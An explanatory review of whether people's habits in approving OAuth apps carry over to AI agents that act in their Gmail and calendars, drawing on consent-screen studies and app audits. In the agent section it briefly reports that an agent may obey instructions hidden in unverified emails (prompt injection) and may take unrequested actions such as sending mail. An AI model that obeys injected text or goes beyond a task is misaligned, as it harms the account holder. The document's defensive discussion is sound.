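# Do people's habits in approving OAuth apps carry over to AI agents that act in their email and calendars?

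## How people give apps and AI agents access to email and calendars

OAuth is the standard that lets one online service act on a person's account at another without needing the password. Google, Microsoft and other email and calendar providers use it to give outside software access to accounts. For example, a travel organiser can collect flight confirmations from the inbox, and a video-call service can add meetings to the calendar. Most people know OAuth as the consent screen, a single page that lists the access requested and has a button to approve it. OAuth 2.0, the version in general use, dates from 2012, so many people have been approving these requests for years.

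People now give AI agents access in the same way. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to fulfil a request. Anthropic's Claude, for example, can search a user's mail, send replies and rearrange the calendar once the user has connected a Google account. The approval looks much like the one for an app, but afterwards the language model chooses which actions to take.

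### An OAuth approval, step by step

Trojanowski's *User Consent Best Practices in the Age of AI Agents*, a guide from the identity software company Curity, gives the example of an app that books restaurant tables and adds a reminder to the diner's calendar. The developer first registers the app with the platform, the company that holds the calendar account, and receives an identifier for it. When a diner chooses to connect a calendar, the app sends the browser to a page at the platform, along with the app's identifier and the scopes it is requesting. A scope is a named piece of access, such as reading email or editing events. Google advises developers to request access only when the app needs it, for instance when the user presses an "Add to Calendar" button, and to avoid asking for everything at the start.

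The platform then signs the user in if necessary and shows a consent screen, which identifies the app and lists the data and services it requests. Some screens let the user approve only part of the list. Google's *How to handle granular permissions* describes a user who gives a productivity app access to their calendar but not to Gmail, although the app requested both. Other screens require a single decision on the whole request. When a company's administrator approves Microsoft permissions for ChatGPT on behalf of the whole organisation, the confirmation page has no separate checkboxes, according to OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT*, so the administrator must accept the complete request or cancel.

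If the user approves at least one permission, Google's server sends the app a code, which the app exchanges for an access token. The app attaches this string of characters to each later request as proof of permission, and never receives the user's password. The token works only within the approved scopes, so a token for the calendar does not open the contacts list.

Access tokens expire quickly, after about an hour at Google. An app that needs access for longer also gets a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens without involving or notifying the user. As a result, the access a user approves once, called the grant, usually lasts until someone revokes it. Li, Tian and Jin (2026) note in *OAuthHub*, a proposal for narrowing what apps can reach, that most platforms withdraw access only after an app hasn't used it for six months, and that a few never do. While access lasts, the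 developer decides when and how often to fetch data, often without notifying the user.

Users can end a grant by removing the app from the list of connected apps in their account settings, which Google allows at any time. Many apps also have their own disconnect button. Revoking the grant makes the refresh token useless, so the app can't get new access tokens. However, the app may keep the data it has already received, according to Google's *Learn about linked apps*, and a user who wants that data deleted has to ask the app's maker.

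### What the user reads

Google publishes a one-line description for each Gmail scope, and Google's *CalendarScopes* does the same for the calendar. These are some that matter for apps and agents alike:

| Scope | Google's description |
|---|---|
| gmail.readonly | "View your email messages and settings." |
| gmail.send | "Send email on your behalf." |
| gmail.compose | "Manage drafts and send emails." |
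| calendar.freebusy | "View your availability in your calendars." |
| calendar.events | "View and edit events on all your calendars." |
| calendar | "See, edit, share, and permanently delete all the calendars you can access" |

The wording can reach the user almost unchanged. *Why do we need the full calendar scope to create events*, a help page from Nylas, explains why people see the line about permanent deletion when a product only needs to create an event. Nylas connects other companies' products to calendars, and it promises not to add, change or delete anything unless its customer's program sends an explicit command. Nylas may well keep that promise, but the scope doesn't enforce it. The scope limits what an app can do with the account, and the developer's code determines what the app does within that limit.

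Scopes are also predefined, so an app may have to request more access than it needs. Li and colleagues point out that a travel feature that needs only flight confirmations has to request access to the whole mailbox, because Gmail offers no narrower scope that would work. A long or alarming list on a consent screen therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the developer is greedy or that a user who approves it is careless.

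Google vets apps before users decide whether to approve them. It sorts Gmail scopes into non-sensitive, sensitive and restricted, and an app that requests sensitive or restricted scopes must pass more checks. Permission to send mail is classed as sensitive, while permission to read all mail is restricted, the strictest category. An app that stores restricted data on its servers must also go through a security assessment. Some users would probably consider permission to send mail more serious, since a message sent to an employer by mistake would trouble them more than another company reading their newsletters.

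### How an agent gets the same access

A connector links an agent to an outside account. To add one to Claude, the user picks the service from a directory and presses a connect button. Anthropic says Claude then takes the user to the service's own sign-in page to review and approve the access. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes nearly identical steps. Google treats the company behind the agent like any other developer, with an identifier, a list of scopes and a pair of tokens, except that a setting marks some of these clients as AI agents.

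AI agents tend to request wide scopes. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* tells users to expect Google's consent screen to mention sending email. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026), a news report from late August, says the permission OpenAI requests for Gmail and Calendar goes well beyond reading. OpenAI says that ChatGPT requests the scopes its enabled actions need. The developer of an ordinary app would give the same reason, but an agent usually has many more actions enabled.

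The larger difference is in how the token is used. In an ordinary app, a programmer has written the instructions for using it in advance. An agent instead has a set of tools, each with a name, a description and a list of inputs, and the model selects among them as it works. Many agents receive their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to other systems. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares it to USB-C. The agent's software gets a list of available tools from a server, such as Google's server for Gmail. The model picks one and fills in the inputs. The software sends the call to the server, which carries it out and returns the result. The model then uses the result to choose its next step.

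In examples from Google's setup guide for agents, a user asks what a colleague called Ariel said in her last email about the marketing plan. The agent calls one tool to search for Ariel's messages and another to fetch the latest thread, then writes a summary. When the user asks it to tell Ariel that the plan is approved, the agent calls a tool that creates a draft, which the user can check and send from Gmail. The model works out the sequence of tool calls from the user's sentence and the tool descriptions, so nobody has to write a program for either request.

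The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers these calls, describes this arrangement as "model-controlled". A server may also change its list of tools over time, so an agent can gain new ways to use access that its user approved months earlier. Trojanowski writes that a person who presses a button to move all files does not expect the program to start sending emails, whereas an agent may decide that an extra action will help with the task. Google warns that an agent may obey instructions hidden in emails from unverified senders, an attack known as prompt injection.

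The user doesn't have to be present for any of this. ChatGPT, for example, offers tasks that start whenever a new Gmail message arrives. An agent with such a task uses its access continually, so a rule that withdraws access after six months without use would never apply to it.

### The grant and the runtime prompt

A person who uses an agent may therefore face two separate decisions. The first is the grant, made on the consent screen when they connect the agent. The second is how to respond to a runtime prompt, which appears when the agent pauses for approval before taking a particular action.

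OpenAI's documentation distinguishes granting access from approving individual actions. ChatGPT's permission settings determine when it asks before using an app. Changing them neither expands nor removes the app's access, and the user has to disconnect the app to remove it. Refusing a runtime prompt stops one email but leaves the agent with access to the account, which the user could have prevented by refusing the consent screen.

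A runtime prompt can also show the actual recipient and text, whereas a consent screen describes kinds of access, for all the mail or all the calendars, before the person knows what the agent will do with them. The MCP specification recommends that the agent's software display a tool's inputs before making the call, partly so that the user can notice if data is about to leak. The server receiving the call can also request confirmation. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced its July revision, it gave the example of a server that pauses a call to ask "Delete 3 files?" Google's own servers send such requests for sensitive calls.

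How often a user sees a runtime prompt depends mostly on the product and its settings. The MCP specification recommends that developers always let a human deny a tool call, but does not require it. By default, Claude asks before it sends, replies to or forwards an email, and the user can answer "Allow once" or "Always allow". Answering "Always allow" gives a standing permission, which also applies to later cases. Claude's users can also block a tool. ChatGPT's options range from asking every time, to reading without asking, to allowing every action in eligible apps. In Claude's Auto mode, actions can go ahead without a prompt unless an automated check flags them as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss risky actions. Standing permissions do not cover some actions. For example, a ChatGPT user who trades assets through a plugin must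 confirm each transaction.

An agent with enough standing permissions resembles an ordinary OAuth app, because the person decides once and the software acts from then on. Without those permissions, the agent prompts its user to make a series of small decisions that users of conventional apps seldom face. Evidence about consent screens applies most directly to the initial grant of access and may not apply to these later prompts.

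Turning an agent off is also a little more complicated than removing an app. Claude has a switch for each connector in each conversation, but switching a connector off leaves Claude signed in to the account. To end its access, users have to click the disconnect button or revoke access in their Google account settings. Disconnecting a Google account from ChatGPT does not automatically delete old chats or saved memories, which may contain information ChatGPT found in the account.

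### Agents that belong to the platform

Some agents come from the company that already holds the user's account, such as an assistant that Google builds into Gmail. Trojanowski explains that a company's own app normally shows no consent screen when it uses that company's services, because the user agreed to the company's handling of the data when opening the account. The user of a built-in agent may therefore see runtime prompts, a settings page or a notice about a new feature, but no third-party consent request.

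A vendor's own product can also need a user's OAuth authorisation. Google Cloud's *Configure OAuth for Google Calendar* describes a setting that administrators change so that employees can authorise a calendar connector for Gemini Enterprise, Google's own product. Trojanowski proposes that vendors treat every agent as a third party, whoever made it, and require explicit consent that expires. Currently, a person can have an agent working in their inbox without ever having made the decision that research on OAuth consent examines.

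### Four habits

Research on apps suggests four habits that people might bring with them to agents.

A person approves access out of habit if they would click the same button whatever permissions the screen listed. For example, they would accept a request to delete whole calendars as readily as a request to see free and busy times, without noticing which it was. With AI agents, this habit can affect more decisions, because people may approve access at the consent screen and then respond to further prompts while the agent runs.

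People may assume that Google vouches for an unknown app because the app's consent screen appears on Google's site after they sign in to Google. Researchers call this trust transfer. With AI agents, it is harder to separate from trust in the agent's maker, which is often well known too. A person who connects Gmail to ChatGPT could be trusting Google, OpenAI or both.

The third habit is accepting broad access because the app seems to need it. People assume that a calendar app needs access to their calendar and do not ask whether it needs to delete anything. The usual result is over-permissioning, or allowing access to data that the task does not need. An agent's function is whatever the user might later ask it to do, so it is hard to name a permission that would look unnecessary.

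Finally, people don't review the access they have granted. They stop using an app and never return to the settings page, so the app keeps access it no longer needs. An agent gives them more to review, including the connector, the standing permission for each tool and any task that runs by itself.

None of this behaviour proves a habit on its own. Someone who reads the screen, understands that the agent will be able to send mail, and decides that the time saved is worth the risk has a considered preference, but makes the same click as someone who approves without thinking. A habit is a response triggered by a familiar setting, so it stays much the same when the facts change in ways the person would care about, whereas a preference changes with them. Researchers can therefore vary the scopes and see whether decisions vary too, or ask people afterwards what they allowed. They can also tell people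 what a grant covers and offer them the chance to withdraw it. People who keep the grant once they know its extent probably wanted it, while surprise followed by revocation suggests habit.

A quick approval is only weak evidence of carelessness, because the person may have decided long ago whether to allow that kind of access. An old permission doesn't show neglect if the person still uses the app. When the screen lets people only accept or cancel, approving the whole list is little evidence that they wanted to grant everything on it.

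### What would show that a habit carries over

A habit carries over if people treat agents a certain way because of what they learned from apps. An experiment would provide the most convincing evidence. Researchers could have one group practice with consent screens on which reading never matters and another with screens on which it does, then give both groups the same agent and compare their decisions. They could also follow the same people across apps and agents. If the people who approve apps without reading the requests also approve agents that way, and general caution or technical knowledge does not explain the link, it is reasonable to conclude that the habit carries over.

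Separate studies of different people can show that the same pattern appears with OAuth apps and AI agents, but not that habits carry over from one to the other. Both situations put a page of vague text between people and something they want, so someone who had never seen an OAuth screen might click through an agent's permission screen just as fast. Evidence of the pattern is still useful to designers who hope to reuse a remedy from consent screens, because they need the behaviour to be similar and may not much care what caused it.

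Researchers also have to compare decisions to connect an agent with decisions to connect an app, and use observed behavior for both, since people's answers to a questionnaire about an imagined agent may differ from what they do with a real one.

If people ignore the scopes an app requests but refuse the same scopes to an agent, that would be evidence against carry-over. So would letting an agent read freely but stopping it whenever it is about to send. Findings don't count either way when an agent shows no consent screen, or asks about an action that no conventional app would have chosen for itself, because there is no earlier behaviour to compare them with.

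## Records and surveys of what people have granted to third-party apps

Many people do not remember which apps they have given access to their accounts, so asking them is unreliable. Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, therefore combined two surveys of Google users with the list of connected apps that Google keeps for each account. They could then compare the access people remembered granting with the access they had granted, and ask people whether they still wanted the apps to have it.

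The first survey, in March and April 2021, recruited 432 people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The researchers explained third-party access, showed a sample consent screen and asked whether participants recalled granting such access. Just over half (225) did, while 203 said no or were unsure. Of those 203, 95 took the second survey, and 52 of the 95 did have an app connected to their account.

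For the second survey, 214 of the original participants installed a browser extension that read the page where Google lists the apps with access to an account. Of these participants, 143 had at least one third-party app. Most of the others had only used Google to sign in to other services, which usually gives the service little more than a name and an email address. The 143 had a median of three apps, though one person had 49. The median grant was 142 days old, and the oldest had lasted almost seven years.

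### What people remember about their apps

The extension selected each person's oldest app, their newest and one at random, or fewer if they had only one or two. Participants answered the same survey questions about each app. Of the 143 people, 33% could not recall authorising at least one of the apps they saw, and 49% had not known that at least one of them had permission to access their account data.

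Those two figures count people, and someone who sees three apps has three chances to be counted, so the rates for individual apps are lower. People saw 345 apps in all. They did not recall approving 76 of them (22%) and had not known about the access that 116 of them (34%) had.

| | Oldest app (143 people) | Newest app (117) | Random app (85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled authorising it | 81% | 74% | 79% |
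| Had not known it could reach account data | 33% | 35% | 33% |
| Used it within the past week | 51% | 43% | 34% |
| Thought its access was beneficial | 59% | 54% | 51% |
| Worried about its access | 22% | 22% | 28% |
| Wanted to remove it | 20% | 30% | 27% |

Balash and colleagues found that people remembered their newest app slightly less often than their oldest, though the difference was not statistically significant. If forgetting over time were the only cause, they should have remembered the newest app best. Forgetting may still play a part, because people often use the apps that have stayed connected for years all the time, which would help them remember those apps.

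People had forgotten approving 76 of the apps and had not known that 116 could reach their data, so in at least 40 cases someone remembered approving an app but did not know about its access. Some of these people may have read the consent screen and later forgotten what it said. Others probably thought of the approval as signing in or installing something.

### Keeping, removing and reviewing apps

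The survey also asked people which apps they wanted to keep or remove. They wanted to keep 224 of the 345 apps (65%) and remove 86 (25%), and were unsure about the rest. Of the respondents, 43% wanted to remove at least one app.

To find out what lay behind these choices, the researchers ran a logistic regression. This method estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the odds of an outcome while the other factors stay fixed. The outcome here was wanting to remove an app, and the model allowed for the fact that each person answered for up to three apps. Three factors stood out:

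- Wanting to change which parts of the account the app could reach multiplied the odds of removal by 5.8.
- Having used the app within the past month cut the odds to about a sixth.
- Thinking that the access was beneficial also cut them to about a sixth.

The 5.8 in the first result is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, so Balash and colleagues overstate the effect when they describe people as 5.8 times more likely to want removal. If people would otherwise want to remove one app in five, multiplying those odds of one to four by 5.8 gives a probability of about 59%, which is roughly three times as likely. The effect is still large, but it's not very surprising, because Google's page at the time offered no way to withdraw a single permission. Anyone unhappy with part of an app's access could only remove the app.

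The results on use and benefit are more informative about habit. People mostly wanted to keep the apps they used and found helpful, which is consistent with a considered preference. But about a quarter of the apps still had access that people no longer wanted them to have, and people noticed only because a survey showed them the list. This is fairly good evidence of neglect, though it would be stronger if people had actually revoked the access. They stated only a preference, and they did so before the survey took them through each app's permissions in detail.

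When asked how often they review the apps with access to their account, 56% said rarely, 24% said never, and 18% said monthly or yearly. After seeing the page, about half of all 214 participants said they would change their settings, and 152 planned to look again in six months. The researchers warn that people may say what they think a researcher wants to hear, and suggest treating such answers as an upper bound on what people would do.

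Some stale grants remain because of misunderstanding rather than neglect. Several participants had deleted an app from their phone and believed that this also ended its access to their Google account. Users of agents could easily make the same mistake by switching a connector off instead of disconnecting it. A record of old grants cannot show whether a person forgot about an app or thinks they removed it.

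Just over half of the participants (53%) agreed that apps should seek their approval each time they access the account, and 27% disagreed. Some agents now do something close to this by showing a prompt before each action. But nobody in this study had to answer such prompts, and people who like the idea may feel differently after twenty of them. Far more participants (89%) wanted to mark particular emails, contacts or calendar events as off limits to every app, which would spare them the repeated decisions.

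### Why "personal info" worried people more than email

Survey participants saw a list of the scopes that each of the three apps held and said how worrying and how necessary they found each one. Of the six most common scopes, the most worrying was "See your personal info, including any personal info you've made publicly available", which left 39% at least moderately concerned. More than 70% were at most slightly concerned about each of the other five, including one that lets an app read, compose, send and permanently delete all of a person's Gmail. The scope that worried people least lets an app edit and delete their calendars.

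This seems backwards, because a stranger with full access to someone's mail can read their bank's messages and write to their employer, whereas much of the "personal info" may already be public. In the version of the paper presented at USENIX Security 2022, Balash and colleagues suggest the discrepancy "may be due in part to trust transference".

Trust in Google could make people calmer about every scope on the list, but it doesn't explain why they were calmer about email than about personal info, since Google's name is behind both. It would explain the ordering only if people trusted Google's vetting more for some kinds of data than for others, and the study has no evidence of that.

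The participants' views of what apps need fit the pattern better. They also considered personal info the least necessary of the six scopes, with 61% calling it unnecessary or only slightly necessary, and rated full Gmail access the most necessary. Those who explained why an app did not worry them cited its need for the permissions 18 times and trust in Google once. An email program has to read email, but it is harder to see why a game needs information about its player. The fit isn't perfect, because 44% saw little or no need for an app to edit and delete their contacts, yet few people worried much about that scope either.

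Vague wording probably adds to the worry. People were less sure what "personal info" meant than they were about any other common scope, and one asked Google to spell it out as name, age, date of birth and street address. The scope for seeing a person's Google email address also covers personal information, but its description says exactly which information. Most people were confident that they understood it, and few were concerned.

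The survey's design may also explain some of the gap. Participants rated only the scopes of apps already connected to their own accounts, so only people who had connected an app with full Gmail access rated that scope. Anyone alarmed by the idea had presumably refused such apps and was never asked about it. Many kinds of apps have access to "personal info", so a broader group rated it. The researchers counted it 177 times among the scopes that apps held, compared with 27 for full Gmail access and 24 for full calendar access. Balash and colleagues ran no statistical tests on the differences between scopes because each participant had a different set of apps.

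People who had already connected an app to their mail or calendar were mostly comfortable with that access, and a vaguely worded request with no obvious purpose bothered them more. The finding doesn't show that people in general would rather share their inbox than their name. For agents, the role of necessity may be the important part, because people who relax once a scope fits the software's purpose will find little to object to in an agent's requests.

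### Whether trust in Google carries over to the apps

Trust transfer may still affect how readily people approve apps, even if it doesn't explain well how they rank their worries. The direct evidence comes from two open questions in the first survey. One asked people who recalled granting access what they had considered beforehand, and seven gave answers that relied on trust in Google. The other asked everyone else what they would consider, and four answered likewise. One person wrote that it was "okay since Google was allowing it", and another that an app must be fine because it had partnered with Google.

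The first question went to 225 people and the second to 203, so about 3% of the first group and 2% of the second gave these answers. The answers show that some people reason this way, but not how common the reasoning is or whether any of the eleven would have refused the same app without Google's name on the screen.

The true share could well be higher, because the questions asked what people considered, and someone who relies on Google may see nothing to consider. Two of the quoted participants said they would think about nothing because they trusted whatever came through Google. Another 31 answers from people who recalled a grant mention no considerations. Some of those people may have relied on Google without saying so, but they may equally have been in a hurry.

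Other answers are evidence against trust transfer. When people wrote about trust, they usually meant trust in the app or website. Across all the open questions, the researchers counted 24 mentions of trusting an app or website, compared with three of trusting Google and the eleven already described. They also counted five mentions of distrusting Google. In 42 answers, people who recalled a grant said they had considered which permissions the app would get, six times as many as mentioned trust by way of Google.

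Material Security's *The Access You Forgot You Granted* (2026) describes a lookalike app that its researchers found in several customers' Google accounts. Material Security sells protection for company email and files. The app, called "gamma.com.ai", came from a developer unrelated to Gamma (gamma.app), a popular AI tool for making presentations. Employees had approved it, apparently because they recognised the name, and so gave it access to their email and files. Google's consent screen may also have reassured them, but the case doesn't show whether it did.

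The belief that Google has approved an app is also partly right. Google vets apps that request sensitive or restricted scopes, so a person who feels reassured by its involvement has some reason to. But Balash and colleagues call the idea of a partnership incorrect, and Google tells users on its consent screen to make sure they trust the app. It would also be a mistake to expect the vetting to confirm that an app requests no more than it needs, or that the company behind it still exists.

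A better test would offer people the same app with the same scopes, once with a well-known platform's name on the consent screen and once with an unfamiliar one. If they approved the first more often, only the name could explain the difference. Until someone shows such an effect, trust transfer is a reasonable hypothesis about OAuth apps, supported by a handful of quotations, and it would be rash to base an argument about agents on it.

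### What marketplace apps request

Surveys of users can't show whether people approve apps carelessly or lack a choice unless we also know what the apps request. In June 2026 the security start-up Offroad published OhAuth, an audit of 2,890 apps, with 1,595 from Google's marketplace for its Workspace office software and 1,295 from the code-hosting site GitHub. FinTech Global's *Identity security rethought as Offroad exits stealth with $7m* reports that Offroad released the audit alongside its own launch and a free catalogue of app permissions. Offroad sells identity-security products to companies, so it had a commercial reason to find problems and publicise them at its launch.

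According to Help Net Security's *OAuth marketplace apps keep access after publishers vanish*, Offroad found that 677 of the apps (23%) request at least one permission beyond their stated function. One of them answers Gmail messages automatically for about 60,000 users and also has permissions for their files, documents and calendars. Another, with more than 3.8 million installations, saves web links to Google Drive but can see, edit and delete every file stored there.

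Philip Shteyn, Offroad's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that most of these apps request the right kind of access but too much of it. About 90% of the apps that the audit flagged in Google's marketplace fit this description, and the other 10% or so request access unrelated to their purpose. On GitHub, unrelated requests make up about 40%. Someone who only checks whether the scopes on a consent screen match the app's purpose would therefore miss the excess access in most of the flagged apps in Google's marketplace.

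An academic study found that excessive requests were far more common. Li and colleagues installed 62 apps from Google's marketplace and found that 50 of them (81%) requested more data than they seemed to need, judging by their descriptions. The two results are so far apart that the teams probably measured different things. Li and colleagues counted a request as excessive even if the platform offered no narrower scope. Their sample was also small, and they chose it for variety. Both figures depend on someone's judgement of what an app needs, so neither is precise to the nearest percentage point.

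Li and colleagues also differ from Shteyn over who is to blame. They mainly blame the platforms for their coarse scopes. Shteyn agrees that these play a part, and the audit gives the example that Google has no scope that lets an app edit a calendar without also letting it delete from it. But he says that in many of the Google cases the developer hasn't used a narrower scope that exists. If he is right, users who assume that an app needs whatever it requests are wrong fairly often.

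The audit also suggests that a marketplace listing guarantees little. Offroad found 206 apps whose publishers' web domains no longer worked, and 89 with domains that anyone could buy. A buyer could send email in the publisher's name, or try to take over its marketplace account and with it the access that users had granted. Shteyn says that Google and GitHub check apps mainly when they approve them for listing. Users who relied on Google's vetting when they approved one of the apps Offroad found may therefore have relied on a check that was years out of date. Offroad reported its findings to both companies, and neither treated them as a security flaw that called for immediate action.

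The audit counts 49 AI apps with broad permission to change data, in which a model may decide what to write and to whom. Together they have at least 81.6 million installations but make up less than 2% of the listings. The count doesn't show whether users hesitated longer over these apps than over others.

Installation figures show roughly how much access apps have been given, not how many people looked at a consent screen and accepted too much. Offroad reports at least 1.82 billion installations for the 677 apps with excessive permissions, a total it got by adding up rounded labels such as "1M+". A person who installs five of these apps is counted five times. An administrator may also have installed an app for an entire company, so thousands of installations can come from one decision.

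Material Security examined 22,332 apps connected to the Google accounts of 21 customers and found that 47% had not been used for 90 days. About a quarter had not been used for 180 days or more, and all of these still had access. This is consistent with what people told Balash and colleagues about seldom reviewing their apps. But employees may reasonably leave reviews to the IT department, which may not know the app exists. Material Security also sells a tool for removing unused grants and chose which customers to study.

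The same records include 356 apps for AI and automation, 325 of which first appeared after the start of 2024. About half held sensitive or restricted scopes. Material Security attributes the growth to employees who connect tools without their employer's approval. If so, many people have recently been approving AI apps through the same screens as other apps. Researchers could use such records to compare how the same people approved older apps and AI apps, but Material Security gives only totals.

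### What a list of grants leaves out

Google's page lists only the apps that a person has approved and not since removed. Such a list is a poor measure of how readily people approve requests, because it doesn't show how many they refused. Someone who accepts every request and someone who turns down nine out of ten may both end up with three connected apps.

The list also can't show what happened when people approved an app. In the survey, 83% of people with apps said they consider how secure an app is before granting access, and 78% said they consider how it will use their data. These figures are high for a group in which half did not know what at least one of their apps could access. The survey asked people to agree or disagree with statements about these considerations, which makes it easy to agree. In response to a more revealing open question, one person who remembered granting access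 said it "was a pop up so I didn't consider it much at all".

There is also weak evidence that people imagine themselves to be more careful than they are. About 14% of those who recalled a real grant said they had considered nothing, compared with about 5% of those describing what they would do. The comparison is suggestive at best, because everyone in the first group remembered approving an app, while most people in the second did not. It is still a reason for caution about studies that ask people how they would treat an agent they have never used.

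Over-permissioning is especially hard to interpret from these records. In the survey, 61% of people had an app with at least one permission that they considered unnecessary. But in 2021 popular services such as Dropbox and Zoom still presented their requests to Google users as all or nothing, so people may have noticed the extra permission, disliked it and decided that the app was worth it.

The participants may not be typical, either. About two thirds of those in the second survey were under 35, and all had agreed, for three dollars, to install a browser extension that read a page of their Google account. People who guard their accounts closely would probably have declined.

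Failing to review old grants is the best supported of the four habits, because people admit to it and their lists of authorized apps confirm it. The evidence on the other three comes from what people remember or believe about decisions they made months earlier. Researchers have to change the consent screen and watch what people do to learn whether they respond to what it contains.

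## Experiments that changed the consent screen

Experiments can help show whether people approve broad access because they want to or because of how the screen presents the request. Researchers show similar people the same request in different forms. If people grant less access when the form changes, the way the original screen presented the request caused some of the approval.

### Facebook's screen and four redesigns

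In *An Online Experiment of Privacy Authorization Dialogues for Social Applications*, Wang, Grossklags and Xu (2013) tested four new designs for Facebook's third-party app consent screen, which then made people accept everything or cancel. They recruited 250 Facebook users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. While participants used their own accounts, a browser extension either replaced Facebook's screen with one of the new designs or left it unchanged. The researchers told participants that the app would let the researchers contact them about later surveys, and that they could refuse it without losing their pay.

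| Screen (50 people each) | What it added | Installed the app | Share of items that installers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's own | Nothing | 42 | 100% |
| Boxes | A box to untick for most items | 37 | 79% |
| Boxes and menu | A choice of who could see the person's activity in the app | 39 | 71% |
| Boxes and marks | Red marks beside email, birthday, home town and location | 30 | 76% |
| Boxes, menu and marks | All of these | 30 | 71% |

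Wang and colleagues expected the boxes to win over people who would otherwise refuse the app, but installations fell slightly, by an amount that chance could explain. The people who installed the app did use the boxes. If a refusal counts as withholding everything, the average person granted 84% of the access the app requested when shown Facebook's own all-or-nothing screen, and 58% when shown the first redesign. So people who saw the all-or-nothing screen granted a good deal of access that they would have withheld if they could.

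The access they left in place is harder to interpret. The boxes started out ticked, so leaving one alone could mean agreement or indifference.

The red marks had a clearer effect on installations. Across the four redesigns, the installation rate was 76% without the marks and 60% with them. (The paper prints 78% for one of the marked designs, but its count of 30 out of 50 gives 60%.) Wang and colleagues appear to have treated Facebook's 84% as an exact figure when they tested the difference, which makes the result look more certain than it is. In an ordinary comparison of Facebook's 42 out of 50 with 30 out of 50, chance would still produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred.

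This is evidence that participants weren't acting purely on reflex, since people who click whatever the screen shows would not have reacted to a red mark. Participants also spent about 28 seconds on the new screens, compared with 9 on Facebook's. However, the new screens were unfamiliar and gave them more to do, and they might have sped up after seeing a few.

The app also offered its users almost nothing, so they lost little by refusing it. In *My Profile Is My Password, Verify Me!*, Egelman (2013) studied people who had more to gain, because logging in with Facebook saved them from creating a new account. The experiment varied the dialog's layout and how much data websites requested. *Cognitive disconnect*, by Robinson and Bonneau, reports that Egelman found people decided whether to use the Facebook login before they saw the permissions. The two results are compatible if people read the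 screen mainly when they are undecided, but neither experiment tested that.

### What people thought a Facebook login allowed

Robinson and Bonneau's own 2014 study looked at what people believed they were approving. They logged in to 177 websites and built a test site, and found that Facebook bundled its eight permissions for writing to a profile. A site that requested one received all eight, and the screen described the bundle as permission to "post to Facebook for you". Facebook told the researchers that broader permissions were easier for users to understand.

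To check, they surveyed 600 people on Mechanical Turk. Half saw a message about reading data and half saw the one about posting, both from an invented site called Hooli.com. Everyone then ticked what they thought the site could do. On average, people identified a reading permission 80% of the time and a writing permission 26% of the time. Although 56% realised the site could publish to their wall, only 9% realised it could add or change photos.

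Robinson and Bonneau describe several of the writing results as worse than guessing, which is a little harsh because it assumes that a guesser would tick half the boxes. An unsure person might well leave them blank. The gap between the reading and writing results is more convincing. It probably reflects the wording, since the reading messages named the data involved while the posting message gave almost no detail.

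People seem to have guessed what a site could do from what they already knew about it. In a second survey, of about 300 people, the researchers put the names of real sites on the same posting message, so every site would have received identical access. Of those who saw Flickr, a photo-sharing site, 22% thought it could add or change photos, compared with 8% for the travel site TripAdvisor. But 25% thought TripAdvisor could announce a person's location, compared with 11% for Flickr.

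In a third survey, many respondents also misunderstood read access. Only 22% of the 99 respondents knew that letting a site view their photos would include albums they had set as visible only to themselves. People can therefore recognise the kind of data on a consent screen and still underestimate how much of it they are sharing.

### Offering people less to approve

Newer experiments suggest that people want narrower access when somebody draws their attention to it. Li and colleagues described three apps to 100 people and randomly showed them either the usual OAuth request or a narrower one. When the request let Zoom view and edit the whole calendar, 42.5% said they were unlikely to agree, compared with 12% when it covered only what Zoom needed for its meetings. The narrower request also cut the share who were unlikely to agree by 56% for an Uber feature that reads travel emails, and by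 78% for a note-taking app that uses Google Drive.

Participants made hypothetical decisions, and each scenario began with a question about what the permission allowed, so everyone had a reason to read the request. The experiment shows what people prefer after reading a request, but it can't show how many would read one while hurrying to join a meeting.

In *Exploring Notice and Choice*, Johnson, Riva and colleagues ran earlier surveys about invented phone apps. Some people could answer only yes or no when asked if they would install an app, while others could also choose "Yes, if I could limit data collection". The extra answer made people more willing to install an app that read their email to keep track of bills. Of the 267 people offered that answer for this app, 34% chose it. Many of those who chose it wanted to share only messages from particular senders, such as their bank. Many Google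 users in Balash and colleagues' survey similarly wanted to put some emails off limits.

Wang and colleagues found no such rise in installations. One possible reason is that Johnson and colleagues let people imagine any limits they liked, while Wang's participants had to work through actual boxes. In Li and colleagues' study, people didn't have to do that work either, because the developer had already narrowed the requests.

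Morkonda, Chiasson and van Oorschot (2023), in *Influences of Displaying Permission-related Information on Web Single Sign-On Login Decisions*, tested a different remedy by showing people a comparison of what each way of logging in to a website would reveal. Of the 50 people who saw the shopping site Rakuten, 25 first chose to log in with Google. The login page did not show that this option requested access to their email messages. After seeing the comparison, only 10 chose it.

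Across four websites and 200 people, 28% changed their choice, mostly to a more private option. Before the comparison, people had mainly cited convenience and existing habits. The real effect may be smaller, because the researchers asked the same question again right after showing privacy information, which hints at the answer they hoped for. People also had other ways to log in, which a single consent screen doesn't offer.

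The comparison came from a browser tool described in *Sign in with ... Privacy* (2022). The tool also lets people turn off individual optional permissions, although the platform may override the change. None of these experiments observed people using Google's current screens, which let them approve some scopes and refuse others. The closest large test of real behaviour concerns cookies. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), which covered more than 80,000 visitors to a German website, more people accepted tracking when they had a yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. But most visitors to a website don't want anything from its cookies, whereas people connect a calendar app because they want it to use their calendar.

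### Asking when the app needs the data

Since version 6.0, Android has let an app request one kind of data at the moment it first needs it. In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017), Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, most of them Google researchers, followed 157 people on their own phones for six weeks. A research app detected participants' permission decisions and immediately asked for their reasons, up to a daily limit.

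People granted 84% of the requests. The same share had installed Wang and colleagues' app from Facebook's own screen, but here many of the approvals look considered. The most common reason, given for 68% of approvals, was wanting a feature that needed the permission, while 10% were to make the screen go away. About half of the participants refused at least one request, and the most common reason for refusing was that they thought the app shouldn't need the data. People chose their reasons from a list, which may have made their thinking look clearer than it was.

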